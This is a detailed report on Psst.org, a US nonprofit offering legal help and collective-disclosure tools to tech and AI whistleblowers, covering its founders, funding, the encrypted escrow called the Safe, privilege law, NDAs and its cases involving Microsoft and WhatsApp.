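# Psst.org: legal help and collective disclosure for tech and AI workers

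## What Psst.org is, who runs it and who pays for it

Psst.org, usually called Psst, is a small US nonprofit that gives free legal and media help to people who have seen something at work that they think the public should know about. It serves tech workers, including those at AI companies, and has also invited government employees to come forward. Three people founded it in September 2024. It is a tax-exempt charity with an address in Baltimore, but according to its *About US* page it runs a virtual office, with staff in the United States and Europe.

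A whistleblower discloses wrongdoing or danger at an organisation they work or worked for, whether to a regulator, a member of Congress, a journalist or the public. Ifeoma Ozoma, who created The Tech Worker Handbook, a free guide for employees in the industry, uses a looser definition that doesn't require wrongdoing: speaking up to improve a situation for others. Her definition suits AI better, because a worker there may be alarmed by something that breaks no law. Psst says in AIWI's *Psst*, an entry in a directory for AI insiders, that almost every AI concern is of this kind because so few rules cover the field.

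People also don't have to accept the label to get help. Psst's entry with an international association of such groups, Whistleblowing International Network's *Psst*, offers help to people who want to pass on what they know and stay behind the scenes. Someone may know only a fragment, such as a suspicious line of code or the existence of a secret department. Psst's best-known tool, an encrypted online store called the Safe, can keep that fragment until a colleague reports something similar.

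Non-disclosure agreements (NDAs), contracts that forbid workers to share their employer's confidential information, help keep workers quiet. In its donation appeal, *We need you*, Psst accuses the power brokers of Washington and Silicon Valley of forcing "draconian NDAs" on employees, and it has planned legal work on NDAs. Companies may also try to silence former employees. In *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*, Breese (2026) reported that Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at Google DeepMind who objected to Google's cloud contract with Israel, helped force the company to reverse its position on gagging former staff.

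### The founders and the story that never came out

Jennifer Gibson is a US lawyer who lives in Britain. She spent ten years at Reprieve, a British human-rights group, where she held the title Head of Extrajudicial Killings and represented relatives of civilians killed by US drones. She told TIME in January 2025 that she had spent that decade watching national security whistleblowers suffer for what they disclosed. Many went to jail with little press attention, and in her view civil society had failed to protect them. She then ran the whistleblower protection programme at The Signals Network, a nonprofit that supports people who give information to journalists. The people she supported included Daniel Motaung, who spoke out about Meta, and Mark MacGann, the source of the Uber Files, a 2022 leak about the ride-hailing company's lobbying.

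Rebecca Petras, a former journalist, headed operations at The Signals Network. Before that, she helped build two other nonprofits, Translators Without Borders and the H2H Network.

Amber Scorah came from publishing and campaigning. She grew up as a third-generation Jehovah's Witness in Vancouver, left the religion and wrote a memoir about it. *SHARED SECRETS*, a WIRED profile (Turk, 2025), reports that her three-month-old son died on his first day of day care in 2015, and that the article she then wrote about parental leave helped New York City employees win better terms. She later co-founded Lioness, which helps workers publish accounts of what they saw at their companies.

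The founders cite a case at Meta as their starting point. Gibson told the Columbia Journalism Review (*Whisper Networking*, 2025) that during the war in Gaza, three insiders each had part of the information on how the company was moderating posts. Two were working with different journalists and the third with a civil society group. Nobody combined what the three knew, and the story never came out, she said.

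Her account is the only one of this episode, and outsiders cannot check it because she named none of the people or outlets involved. It also leaves open whether publication stopped because the evidence was scattered, since editors drop stories for many reasons. If that was the cause, the remedy is fairly clearly to have someone who can notice that three separate sources are describing the same thing. Petras gave CJR a different reason for starting Psst. She said the usual practice of supporting whistleblowers one at a time could not solve "the supply issue", because a handful of people willing to take the risk will never bring out enough information. She is concerned with people who stay silent because nobody wants to be first, so the case of the Meta insiders, who had all come forward already, does not bear on her point.

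Gibson also favoured groups because her impression, from the cases that reached her, was that whistleblowers who came forward together tended to fare better than those who did so alone. This was partly because the company could not tell at once whom to punish, and partly because former colleagues often stop talking to a person who speaks out.

Psst began accepting submissions on 20 January 2025, the day of Donald Trump's second inauguration and about a month later than planned.

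### Board, staff and a change at the top

Four people sit on the board. Mary Inman, the chair, is a partner at the law firm Whistleblower Partners. She has represented whistleblowers for thirty years under the False Claims Act (the US law against defrauding the government) and the reward programmes of agencies such as the Securities and Exchange Commission. Mark MacGann was the source of the Uber Files. Ed Pierson, a former senior manager at Boeing's 737 factory in Renton, Washington, became known as the 737 MAX whistleblower. Kelly Richmond Pope is an accountant and fraud examiner who directed a documentary about the largest municipal fraud in US history. Psst describes all four as founding members, but AIWI's mid-2025 entry lists only Inman, MacGann and Pierson.

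The board has a great deal of first-hand experience of the harm disclosure can do to whistleblowers. The group is also close-knit, as MacGann now helps oversee a lawyer who once supported him as a whistleblower. None of the four biographies mentions work at an AI company.

Psst had five employees in August 2025, plus a network of outside lawyers who work for free or for a share of any award, according to *Nonprofit connects tech whistleblowers to improve AI oversight* (Jones, 2025). Kristin Brown, the staff attorney, came from The Signals Network, as did Gibson and Petras. By the summer of 2026, Psst also had a manager for community and digital work, who had started as an intern, and a law student on a summer fellowship. It advertised an unpaid, year-long legal fellowship for 2026–27, with the fellow to be funded by a university, law firm or similar body. It also sought a freelance engineer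 to work on the next version of the Safe for about three months.

At first the founders shared the leadership. The tax return for 2024 lists Scorah as president, Petras as treasurer and Gibson as secretary. That changed on 27 February 2026, when Psst (2026) announced Gibson's appointment as executive director. The announcement credits Petras as a founder but lists no current post for her.

Petras signed the organisation's tax return as treasurer in November 2025, but by the summer of 2026 she was not on its staff list, which suggests that she left her day-to-day role in between. She and Scorah have also co-founded Back Channel, according to its *The founders* page. Back Channel aims to connect organisations, funders and company insiders who work on holding AI companies to account. It complains that people are "working in silos", and Gibson made a similar complaint about the Meta sources.

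Scorah's position is less clear. Psst's summer 2026 staff list still names her as co-founder and director. Her contributor biography, Tech Policy Press' *Amber Scorah*, describes her as co-founder of Back Channel and says she "previously" co-founded Psst, though the word may refer only to the order in which she started the two organisations. Two of Psst's three founders now have a second project in the same field, and Gibson alone holds the top job.

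### The money

Psst gave the most precise figures for its funding on Manifund, a website where charitable projects look for backers. It reported a single grant of $400,000 from the "Silicon Valley Community Fund", about 96 per cent of the total, and $16,000 from individuals. Psst wanted more money for a second version of the Safe, with better checks on who is depositing and a language model to spot patterns. It also wanted money for publicity among tech and government workers, including paid spots on podcasts.

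The grant does not appear in Psst's only public tax return, the short form it filed for 2024 under taxpayer number 33-1775362. Siviq's database of nonprofit filings reproduces the form on its *Psstorg Incorporated* page.

| Psst's 2024 return | Amount |
|---|---|
| Contributions, gifts and grants | $19,500 |
| Programme service revenue | $70,000 |
| **Total revenue** | **$89,500** |
| Payments to independent contractors | $45,635 |
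| Travel and legal set-up costs | $7,129 |
| Rent, utilities and maintenance | $1,017 |
| Printing and postage | $45 |
| **Total spending** | **$53,826** |
| **Left at the end of the year** | **$35,674** |

All three founders reported working forty hours a week for no pay. Psst uses cash accounting, which records money when it arrives, so a grant agreed in late 2024 and paid in 2025 would appear in the 2025 return. That is the most likely explanation for the missing $400,000, and it would fit with Psst having five employees by August 2025. Until the 2025 figures are public, Psst's own statement is the only evidence for the size of the grant.

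The $70,000 in programme service revenue is odder, because on a US tax return that term means income from services a charity provides as part of its mission, and Psst does not charge the people it helps. Another organisation may have paid it for work, or someone may have entered a grant on the wrong line. Psst did not explain the sum in the return and left it out of the schedule showing how much of a charity's support comes from the public.

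Psst's finances directly affect its clients. AIWI's 2026 entry *Psst.org* lists legal fees, court costs, living expenses, security and mental health care among the expenses Psst may cover, case by case. In 2025, AIWI had described "a small defense fund". Crowdfunding does not seem to have filled it. On the donation site Every.org, where Psst has a page titled *Psst.org*, an appeal for $10,000 to help one client move between safe houses and change his identity had raised nothing.

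### Who stands behind the grant

The "Silicon Valley Community Fund" is very probably the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, based in Mountain View, California. CJR repeated Psst's wording but described the funder as "a prominent regional charity", which fits the Foundation. According to Siviq, the Foundation had $12.3 billion in assets in 2024 and spent $3.4 billion that year. A grant of $400,000 is about one dollar in every 8,500 of that spending.

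The Foundation's name may not identify the original donor. InfluenceWatch, a conservative watchdog's website, says the Foundation makes most of its grants through donor-advised funds, which are accounts inside a public charity. A donor pays money in, takes the tax deduction immediately, and later recommends which organisations should receive it. The charity legally makes the grant, so its name goes on the record and the donor's can stay off it. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Where Tech, Politics and Giving Meet* (2024) reported that the Foundation's donors gave out nearly $4.6 billion in 2023. Psst's grant could easily have come this way, given how common the route is, but no direct evidence shows that it did.

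Petras later described the money differently, telling Jones in August 2025 that it came from a private tech foundation and individual donors. The Silicon Valley Community Foundation is a public charity, which US tax law distinguishes from a private foundation, and it serves a region, not an industry. Petras may have been speaking loosely, or a private foundation funded by a technology fortune may have sent the $400,000 through an account at the Community Foundation, or a new funder may have arrived by then. In its own appeal for support, Psst credits only "donations and grants", which doesn't show which explanation is right.

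The founders declined to name the individual donors when CJR asked, which US law allows. Charities report large contributors to the tax authority, but the public copy of Psst's return has the names and amounts blanked out.

Psst has a stronger reason than most charities to keep its donors' names private. People who give it small sums may well be tech workers, and if their names were public, an employer looking for the source of a leak would have a list to start from. Wealthier donors also have reason to fear government retaliation. When Psst opened the Safe, TIME was reporting that Trump had already used the power of the state against perceived enemies, with the support of some of Silicon Valley's richest men. Anonymity does not give donors access to the Safe. According to AIWI, only Psst's legal team can decrypt a request for help.

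But Psst itself complains that the powerful "hide behind closed doors" and treat transparency as "a dirty word", and when it announced Gibson's appointment it promised to go on "injecting transparency into tech". A company embarrassed by one of Psst's clients would surely accuse it of inconsistency. An engineer at an AI company who is deciding whether to trust Psst has a more practical reason to want to know whether the money came from that company's founder or a rival's. A funder who never sees a deposit can still influence which companies and which kinds of harm an organisation pursues, especially when that funder supplies nearly the whole budget.

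Others in the field disclose more about their funding. The Whistleblower and Source Protection Program (WHISPeR), which defends people prosecuted for leaking government secrets, posts its tax returns. WHISPeR's *Financials* lists Arnold Ventures, Fritt Ord and the Reva & David Logan Foundation as funders, and groups individual donations together without naming the donors. MacArthur Foundation's *The Signals Network* page shows a three-year, $600,000 grant to the founders' former employer, starting in 2026.

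WHISPeR's list protects the people who most need it and still shows where the institutional money comes from. Psst could do the same. The risk of exposing tech workers justifies silence about the $16,000, but it hardly applies to a foundation that gave $400,000. Even if a private person recommended that grant and wants to stay anonymous, Psst could say whether its main funder has a stake in any of the companies whose workers it invites to come forward.

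## The Safe: how reports are stored and matched

Psst built the Safe to deal with what Gibson calls the "first mover problem". Several people at a company may share a concern, but the first to speak bears most of the risk and, as she told TIME, "nobody wants to be first". Each of them keeps quiet and so never learns about the others.

Two members of Psst's board have faced this problem themselves. MacGann waited many months to disclose what he knew about Uber because he hoped a colleague would go first, according to the Global Investigative Journalism Network article *New Tools to Reduce the Risks for Whistleblowers*. Pierson, quoted in engineer Nora Trapp's account of her work for Psst, thinks the public might have had a fuller picture of Boeing's problems sooner if he could have found other worried employees.

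In an information escrow, a third party holds a report and releases it only when a condition agreed in advance is met, such as the arrival of a second, similar report. This lets a worker record a concern without having to act on it alone.

### Callisto and the trouble with a single holder

Gibson told GIJN that she loosely modelled the Safe on the Callisto Vault, a tool for college students to report sexual assault. A student can ask Callisto to hold her allegation until someone else accuses the same person. In *Finding Safety in Numbers with Secure Allegation Escrows*, Arun, Kate and colleagues (2018) reported that Callisto was running at 13 universities with more than 100,000 students. Survivors who visited their university's Callisto site were five times as likely to report an assault as those who did not, and the average delay before a student reported fell from 11 months to 4.

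Those figures probably make the tool look more effective than it is, since a student who looks up a reporting site is likely to be closer to reporting already. Matching reports is also easier for Callisto than for the Safe. Two students who accuse the same man can both give his name, but two engineers worried about the same AI model may describe the problem in quite different terms or hold different evidence about it.

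Arun and colleagues focused mainly on the risks of having one organisation run the escrow. A powerful person or company then has a single target to break into or coerce, and could learn of allegations early, suppress or alter them, or retaliate against the people who made them. Distrust of the organisation can also prevent matches, because a victim who doesn't trust it won't file, and another victim who does file is left without a match.

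Their alternative divides each allegation among several independent organisations, so that only a majority of them acting together could read it early. Each person also chooses how many matching allegations must exist before theirs is released. If three people make matching allegations with thresholds of two, three and five, all three stay sealed because the third person wanted five. If a fourth person then files with a threshold of three, the system releases all but the allegation with the threshold of five. Arun and colleagues think that one or two corroborators may be little better than none for someone accusing an employer, and that a threshold of 50 could be more appropriate.

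### How uptake limits matching

A threshold of 50 would make most people safer, but almost nobody would ever reach it. Even much lower thresholds can be hard to reach. Suppose five employees share a concern and each independently has a 10 per cent chance of depositing it. For any one depositor, the chance that none of the other four deposits is 0.9⁴, or about 66 per cent, so the chance of at least one match is about 34 per cent. If the escrow required two other reports, the chance would be only about 5 per cent.

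If each person's chance of depositing rises to 30 per cent, the depositor has a 76 per cent chance of at least one match and a 35 per cent chance of at least two.

The original 34 per cent also drops to 19 if only half of the colleagues who deposit describe the concern in a way that someone would recognise as the same. Real deposits are unlikely to be independent, because a bad product launch or a round of dismissals could prompt several people at once, and that would improve the odds. But in every version of the calculation, matching depends on how many people at the same company know about the escrow and trust it enough to use it.

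### What happens to a deposit

The Safe opened in January 2025 and is built on Hush Line, an open-source tip line from the nonprofit Science & Design. Psst first asks visitors whether they are using a computer, phone or network from work. If they are, the employer may already have logged the visit, and Psst advises them to leave, clear the browser's cache and come back on a personal device with no employer software. It also recommends Tor Browser, which hides a visitor's network address.

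The worker describes the concern in writing. The Safe does not accept document dumps, according to AIWI, so the lawyers start from this description and can discuss any evidence later.

A worker can leave the deposit encrypted until it matches another, send it to Psst's lawyers immediately, or store it privately with a date stamp in case they want to act later. Anyone who picks either of the first two options confirms that they are seeking legal advice. Psst relies on this confirmation to bring the deposit under attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential communications with a lawyer from forced disclosure. It is unclear whether the private storage option works. GIJN reported in late 2025 that an archiving option of this kind was not yet operational, and in August 2026 Psst was still offering the option in the same words.

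Depositors can tag their reports with the organisation, the department and the type of concern. Psst's lawyers compare the tags by hand. When two deposits look alike, a lawyer decrypts both to confirm the match, then contacts each depositor to discuss the legal options. Neither depositor learns who the other is or what the other wrote unless they decide otherwise.

Hush Line carries messages in only one direction, so the lawyers can reach a depositor only through the contact details left with the deposit. Psst recommends using a Signal or encrypted email account. A person waiting for a match has to keep that account open, possibly for years. Psst aims to reply within three business days to people who ask for help straight away.

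Descriptions of the process differ on when a depositor consents. According to Psst's home page, a depositor whose information is matched "can choose" to have it decrypted and sent to the lawyers. TIME likewise reported that Psst matches two people if both consent. Under Psst's more detailed instructions, a worker agrees to the whole matching procedure when making the deposit, and a lawyer reads the account before contacting the worker.

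The difference matters most when the tags are misleading. Two people at one company might both choose "AI safety" but describe unrelated problems, and a lawyer would then have read two accounts whose writers had asked Psst to keep them sealed until there was a match. The tags may also identify a writer while the deposit is still encrypted, because the lawyers must be able to read them. In a department of six people, the department's name and the type of concern may be enough.

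Gibson told TIME that she wanted a later version in which "even I don't see it unless there's a match". For now, Psst's lawyers hold the key, and a worker who chooses to wait must trust them not to use it early.

### What the encryption protects

The depositor's browser encrypts the text with a public key before sending it, and only someone with the matching private key can read it. A thief who copied the server's database would therefore get unreadable text. Hush Line's documentation states that anyone watching the network can see a visitor's IP address and the site they visited, unless the visitor uses Tor. The developers also accept that they must comply with legitimate legal requests, and they try to hold as little as possible that a court might want.

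The encryption in the browser depends on JavaScript, which Psst asks visitors to enable. Tor Browser's strictest security setting turns JavaScript off, so a depositor who follows the advice to use Tor and then picks that setting for extra safety could lose the encryption that keeps the text from the server.

Open Technology Fund (2024) published an outside security review of Hush Line in July 2024. Its scope included the source code of Hush Line's first version, which had no user accounts or back-end database. The findings are of limited use to someone deciding whether to trust the Safe, because the Safe opened six months after the review, has accounts and stores deposits.

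When the Safe opened, TIME listed three weaknesses. A lawyer has access to the decryption key, so an adversary could sue Psst to try to get it. The Safe runs in a browser, which makes it marginally more vulnerable than an app such as Signal, because users must trust both the browser and the website's server. Legal privilege doesn't protect a deposit from people who ignore the law. Micah Lee, an engineer on Hush Line, told TIME that the Safe met an important need but had "some security and usability tradeoffs".

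Gibson accepted these limits but replied that the status quo was riskier because, as Petras also argued, too few people will speak out alone. That is a good argument for Psst's existence, but it is less help to an individual worker, whose risk depends on what they would have done otherwise. Using the Safe is much better than emailing a journalist from a work laptop, but it creates a record that an employer might one day try to obtain, which is a new risk for someone who would otherwise have told nobody.

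### Proving where a depositor works

In 2025, Harvard's Applied Social Media Lab built prototypes for checking that depositors work where they claim to and for matching their reports, which the current Safe does poorly or by hand. The lab designed three ways to check where depositors work without asking for their names.

One method uses network addresses. Large organisations own known blocks of addresses. Every address beginning with 17, for example, belongs to Apple, so a connection from one indicates that the visitor is on Apple's network. But Apple could see its employee connecting to Psst, so the lab hides the destination with a technique called domain fronting. The worker's browser appears to connect to an ordinary website, and an instruction inside the encrypted connection redirects the request to Psst's server. The server checks the address and returns a signed token, which the worker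 can use later to prove their link to Apple.

Trapp concedes that smaller organisations have no recognisable block of addresses and that outsiders sometimes use a company's network. The method also requires workers to connect from work, which Psst warns them not to do. Domain fronting hides the destination from the network, but it would not hide the screen from monitoring software on a company laptop.

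Another method uses work email checks that sites such as LinkedIn and GitHub have already done. The lab wrote a browser extension, using an open-source tool called TLSNotary, that records what LinkedIn sent to the user's browser and produces a cryptographic proof that LinkedIn had verified an address at the company. The extension leaves out the user's name and full email address. The employer isn't involved, but the method works only for people who have verified a work address. Former employees can use it if they did so before they left, so the proof can't show that someone still works there.

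The last method uses email. Company mail servers attach a cryptographic signature to outgoing messages, originally to combat spam. The lab's tool generates a random grocery list, which the worker sends from a work address to a personal one. The worker then uploads the message, and a server checks the signature and the list. Without the list, anyone who had received an email from the company could upload it and pose as its sender.

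The message looks to the employer like it is about shopping, but the employer may well keep a copy. If the employer ever obtained the list from the verifying server, it could search its saved mail to find who sent the message. The uploaded message would normally also include the sender's address, so the worker has to trust the server to discard that address.

### Matching without a human reader

The lab designed a matching system called the Rendezvous Protocol, which resembles the scheme Arun and colleagues proposed. The depositor's device encrypts the report so that only the chosen recipient, such as Psst, can read it. The device then splits the encrypted report into fragments and sends them to independent servers run by different organisations. Each report carries a proof of employment and a label such as "Company Y, Fraud". When enough reports with the same label have arrived, each server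 separately sends its fragments to the recipient, who reassembles and decrypts the reports.

The recipient doesn't need every fragment. With five servers and a minimum of three, for example, two could fail or come under hostile control without blocking or forcing a release. Even if enough servers colluded, they would obtain only the encrypted report. If a court ordered Psst to hand over a waiting deposit, Psst would not have it, which largely answers TIME's concern about lawsuits.

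The protocol has limitations. The recipient sets the number of matching reports required, whereas Arun and colleagues let each person who files choose it. The servers also match reports only by label, so if one engineer files a concern under "fraud" and a colleague files the same concern under "AI safety", the servers won't match the two reports.

Trusted hardware could allow a more flexible comparison. Some processors have a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment, whose contents even the machine's owner cannot inspect. The depositor's device can check which program is running there before sending anything. That program could read the reports themselves and look for similarities without anyone seeing them. Depositors would have to trust the chip's manufacturer, and Trapp notes that some manufacturers have a history of security flaws. She suggests using hardware from several manufacturers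 and combining it with the Rendezvous Protocol.

Neither design prevents planted reports. A company could ask a loyal employee to file a false concern, labelled as a real one would be, and the employee would pass every check of where they work. If Psst's lawyers got in touch about a match, the company would know it had a real whistleblower. A planted report also defeats the protection of splitting reports into fragments, because it can make the servers release a genuine report to the recipient too early.

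Arun and colleagues consider every allegation escrow vulnerable to this kind of probing. They propose tying each allegation to a real identity and revealing that identity to a designated authority after a match, so that anyone who planted a false report would risk exposure. *Cryptography for #MeToo* describes a similar protocol, WhoToo, which is also meant to make false accusations traceable. Psst would struggle to do the same because the vast majority of its clients want to remain anonymous. Its best defence is the lawyer who reads both accounts before contacting anyone and may notice that one lacks substance. Lawyers still do this under the Rendezvous Protocol, once the servers have released the reports.

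### A late second version and a small first year

Psst sought money on Manifund for the second version of the Safe, which it originally planned to have running in early 2025. Staff were still doing the matching in August 2025, Jones reported. In June 2026, Psst was advertising for an engineer to build the new version with trusted hardware and an improved check on depositors. Psst's *Safe* page still lists pattern recognition as a feature of "upcoming versions".

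The advertisement mentions the Harvard prototypes but not splitting deposits among independent servers. If Psst builds only the hardware part, its lawyers will no longer be able to read waiting deposits, which would be a real improvement. But one organisation would still run the whole system, and a worker who distrusted Psst would have no more reason to use the escrow.

Psst has probably missed few matches because of the delay so far. Gibson told GIJN that Psst received roughly 100 requests for support in its first year, including deposits in the Safe from 55 employees. Most people wanted to speak to a lawyer right away. She said the system had found at least one match, though she could not give details, and that Psst needed to make the feature better known. She hoped for a couple of hundred requests and more people using the matching by the end of the second year.

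A lawyer can compare the tags on 55 deposits without an algorithm, but the deposits come from across the technology industry and government, so few companies are likely to account for more than one or two. People who go straight to a lawyer may still help if their accounts match one already in the Safe. But workers who want others to come forward with them have little reason to leave a report while the Safe is nearly empty, and it will stay that way until more people leave reports.

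## What Psst's lawyers do, and the cases they have taken

AIWI advises people who want to speak to one of Psst's lawyers straight away to send a first message describing their concern, the kind of help they want and how to reach them. The first consultation can be anonymous, but a lawyer who has to read someone's employment contract will eventually learn their identity. In urgent cases, people can write to the lawyers on Signal.

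Psst wants to hear from people as early as possible, because its lawyers can do more to limit the risk before a client has told anyone else. GIJN tested the intake process and found that Psst even advises people to consider avoiding their employer's HR hotline.

### From first conversation to disclosure

The lawyers first help the client work out whether the conduct is wrong, whether it is illegal and what the client could lose by revealing it. Psst's *How we can help* offers a "gut-check" to people who aren't sure. The client then decides whether to go to a regulator, a member of Congress, a journalist or nobody.

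That choice affects the client's legal protection and what is likely to happen next. A regulator can demand documents and punish a company, and US law protects reports to regulators better than most other disclosures. But a regulator can do little about conduct that breaks no rule, and Psst says almost every AI concern is about such conduct. A journalist can still report on it, at greater legal risk to the source.

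If the client chooses the press, Psst gathers the details before approaching anyone, so the reporter gets more than a raw tip. Scorah told CJR that Psst looks for a journalist who specialises in the subject. It may also put a client in touch with a reporter already investigating the same company. After publication, Psst helps clients meet officials, prepare for congressional hearings or turn their story into a book or film. It also refers them to mental health specialists and to people who have been through the experience.

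Psst does not take cases involving classified information. It also declines individual labour disputes with little public interest, but will help those workers find a specialist lawyer. It tells people not to attach documents to their first message.

Psst accepts tech workers from anywhere in the world, but its two staff lawyers hold only US licences. Psst lists Gibson as licensed in California and Brown in New York and Washington DC. Gibson lives in Britain, but her biography lists no British qualification. The two can tell an engineer in London or Bangalore how US law treats a disclosure about an American company. But whether the employer may dismiss that engineer depends mostly on local law, and Psst would need a local lawyer to advise on it. Confidentiality rules for lawyers also differ between countries, so a foreign court might not protect a conversation that a Californian court would.

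Psst may also need local legal help within the United States. Microsoft, for example, has its headquarters in Washington State, and neither lawyer's biography lists a licence to practise there.

According to AIWI, the defence fund excludes no type of expense and can pay costs in advance, which helps clients who can't afford to hire a lawyer first and claim the money back later. Psst gives priority to AI and tech cases, but with only one large grant disclosed, of $400,000, it could hardly pay for years of litigation against Meta or Microsoft. A client who wants to sue therefore needs an outside firm that will represent them for free, and finding one may help them more than money from the fund.

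### What attorney-client privilege covers

Attorney-client privilege covers a confidential conversation with a lawyer only if the client is seeking legal advice, so Psst makes depositors confirm that they are seeking it before its lawyers contact them. Without that confirmation, a company could argue that the depositor was only tipping off a campaign group.

The wording of an online form can decide such an argument. In a 2005 case published by Justia, a law firm had posted a questionnaire to find potential clients, and four people who answered it had ticked a box agreeing that they were not requesting legal advice. The trial judge ordered disclosure of their answers, mainly because of that box. The appeals court overruled the judge because the four had been looking for a lawyer and the form did not state that they were giving up confidentiality. Psst's depositors confirm that they are requesting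 legal advice, so they should be in a stronger position.

Someone who stores a note privately in the Safe gives no such confirmation, and no lawyer receives the note. Psst says on its home page that privilege protects the whole Safe, but a court might well decide that it does not cover a private note.

Psst also promises that nobody can compel its lawyers to disclose their advice, which is too strong because a company can challenge a claim of privilege and a judge then decides whether it holds. Privilege does not protect, for example, a client who uses a lawyer's help to commit a crime or fraud.

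Attorney-client privilege protects conversations between a client and a lawyer but not the underlying facts, as the US Supreme Court held in *Upjohn* in 1981. If an engineer tells Gibson that a model failed a safety test, the company's lawyers cannot ask the engineer what she said to Gibson, but they can ask her under oath whether she knew about the test and whether she told a reporter. Once she publishes information, it is no longer confidential, and if she reveals the legal advice she received, she may lose the privilege that protects it.

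Inman, who chairs Psst's board, explains in the Tech Worker Handbook that privilege also would not apply to a meeting that includes people the lawyer doesn't represent in the same matter. US courts often treat publicity advice as separate from legal advice, so a client's conversation with Psst's media staff about how to tell a story may be less protected than one with Gibson about whether to tell it.

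### The contracts that keep workers quiet

Tech workers often sign one confidentiality agreement when they join a company and another when they leave. The second may include a non-disparagement clause, a promise not to criticise the company even with information that is already public. Until May 2024, OpenAI threatened in its exit papers to take away shares that departing employees had already earned if they refused to sign such a promise. For someone whose savings are mostly in company shares, that could cost far more than losing a job. OpenAI dropped the threat after Vox reported it.

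Mandatory arbitration sends disputes to a private decision-maker instead of a court. Bloomberg Government's *Meta Manager Must Arbitrate Reprisal Claim Over Sex Bias Reports* (2025) reports that a former Meta employee tried to keep a retaliation claim in court under a 2022 law on sexual harassment disputes. The judge ruled that the law did not apply because the suit did not adequately allege harassment.

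The former Facebook executive Sarah Wynn-Williams, who is not among Psst's public clients, has faced both kinds of term. An arbitrator temporarily barred her from promoting her memoir about the company or disparaging Meta. She sued, arguing that Meta had violated her right to free speech, according to Law360's *Facebook's Ex-Policy Director Sues Meta Over Gag Order*. Law360's *Facebook Whistleblower Fights For Right To Promote Memoir* reported Meta's reply that she had agreed to arbitrate such disputes when she accepted a $780,000 payout.

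A worker can usually discuss these contracts safely with a lawyer. The Tech Worker Handbook's *Working with Lawyers* page says flatly that doing so does not breach an NDA. Two federal rules also limit what the contracts can forbid.

The first is Rule 21F-17 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets. It bars anyone from impeding a person's direct communication with SEC staff about a possible violation of securities law, including by enforcing a confidentiality agreement or threatening to. The SEC can act even if the agreement has silenced nobody. In 2015 it fined the engineering company KBR $130,000 over a confidentiality form for witnesses in internal investigations, although it knew of no employee the form had stopped from reporting. The rule also applies to private companies, which matters in AI because several leading developers grew large before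 going public. But it protects only communications with the SEC.

The other limit is in section 1833(b) of title 18 of the US Code. It gives a person immunity under federal and state trade-secret law for disclosing a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law". The immunity also covers documents filed under seal in a lawsuit. An employer that leaves notice of this immunity out of an employee's confidentiality contract cannot recover extra damages or legal fees from that employee in a federal trade-secret case.

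Section 1833(b) does not protect disclosures to journalists. It also does not excuse breaking into a computer system, so a worker who copies files without authority may still be liable for taking them. This is a good reason for Psst to refuse document dumps.

Suppose two engineers at an AI company learn that a model gave useful help with making a pathogen during testing, and that managers released it anyway. Suppose also that no law required the company to act on the test. One engineer knows that the company told investors the model had passed, so she can report suspected fraud to the SEC, and both federal rules protect her when she does. The other knows only of something dangerous but legal. He has no violation to report, so neither rule protects him. Unless a law written specifically for AI workers covers him, his best protection may be staying anonymous.

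### When clients disagree

Psst's lawyers may advise several people from the same company, and those people may want different things. One client may have left the company and want to speak to a newspaper immediately. Another may still work there and want to stay silent until her shares vest. Publication could expose the second client even if the article never mentions her. A lawyer who urges the first client to wait is putting the second client's interests ahead of the first's.

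The American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct, on which most states base their own rules, treat this as a conflict of interest if there is a significant risk that duties to one client will limit the lawyer's work for another. The lawyer can continue only if they reasonably believe they can represent both well and each client gives informed consent, confirmed in writing. California, where Gibson holds her licence, also requires written consent. Clients must understand the risks and alternatives before they agree.

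Confidentiality makes joint representation harder for Psst than for most law offices. According to the official commentary on the Model Rules, joint representation will almost certainly be inadequate if one client asks the lawyer to keep relevant information from the other. Psst promises every depositor this secrecy until they decide otherwise. Its lawyers can keep that promise while they advise each person separately, but a joint disclosure would normally require the clients to share what they know with each other. If the clients later fall out, the lawyer will ordinarily have to stop representing all of them, possibly just as the employer starts looking for the source of the disclosure.

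The Safe's consent screen describes how the lawyers compare deposits but not what happens if matched clients disagree, so a click on it would be a poor substitute for a conversation about conflicts. Psst could also refer one of the clients to an independent lawyer from its outside network, which would be safer once the clients' interests diverge.

Psst's own interests can also conflict with a client's. It exists to bring information to the public and promises clients "maximum impact", but some clients would do best to say nothing. Its lawyers have to tell them so, even if Psst loses an important story.

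### Microsoft and the oil companies

In what GIJN calls Psst's first case, former Microsoft employees disclosed that the company was pitching its AI to oil companies while promoting the same technology as a way to cut carbon emissions. The Atlantic published the story as "Microsoft's Hypocrisy on AI". AIWI names one of the employees, Holly Alpine, and says the contracts were intended to increase fossil fuel extraction dramatically.

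This was a collective disclosure, and Gibson cited it to TIME as an example of the protection a group can offer. Alpine is publicly named, so the group did not keep her anonymous, though it may have protected colleagues who were never named. AIWI, GIJN and TIME do not report any response from Microsoft or any change in its dealings with oil companies.

The case is also an example of a concern about conduct that may be entirely legal. Selling software to an oil company is ordinary business. The former employees' main complaint was that it contrasted with Microsoft's climate claims, so a journalist was a more natural recipient than a regulator.

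### Attaullah Baig and WhatsApp

Attaullah Baig is Psst's best-documented client, and he came forward alone. He joined Meta's WhatsApp in 2021 and says he was its head of security. According to his lawsuit, about 1,500 engineers had unrestricted access to user data, and attackers were taking over about 100,000 accounts a day. He also alleges that Meta blocked features his team had built to reduce the harm.

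Bloomberg Government's *Ousted WhatsApp Security Exec Sues Meta After Whistleblowing* (2025) gives his account of what followed. In January 2024 he wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and its general counsel about alleged violations of SEC rules and of a 2020 order by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection regulator. He filed a report with the SEC in November and told Zuckerberg about it in December. He then told Meta that he had filed a retaliation complaint with the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the labour agency that handles them. Meta dismissed him in February 2025.

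Gibson was one of his lawyers. Psst advised him on his disclosure and helped him find an employment lawyer who would take the case at no cost to him. The law firm Schonbrun Seplow Harris Hoffman & Zeldes also represents him in the suit he filed in September 2025 against Meta and Zuckerberg. He wants his job back, lost pay and damages.

Meta says it dismissed Baig for poor performance. In an AFP report carried by Channels TV, the company said several senior engineers had independently judged his work below expectations. It also disputes his title, describing him as a first-level software engineering manager with several directors above him. Gibson responded by sending journalists a press release and emails in which Meta employees called Baig head of security.

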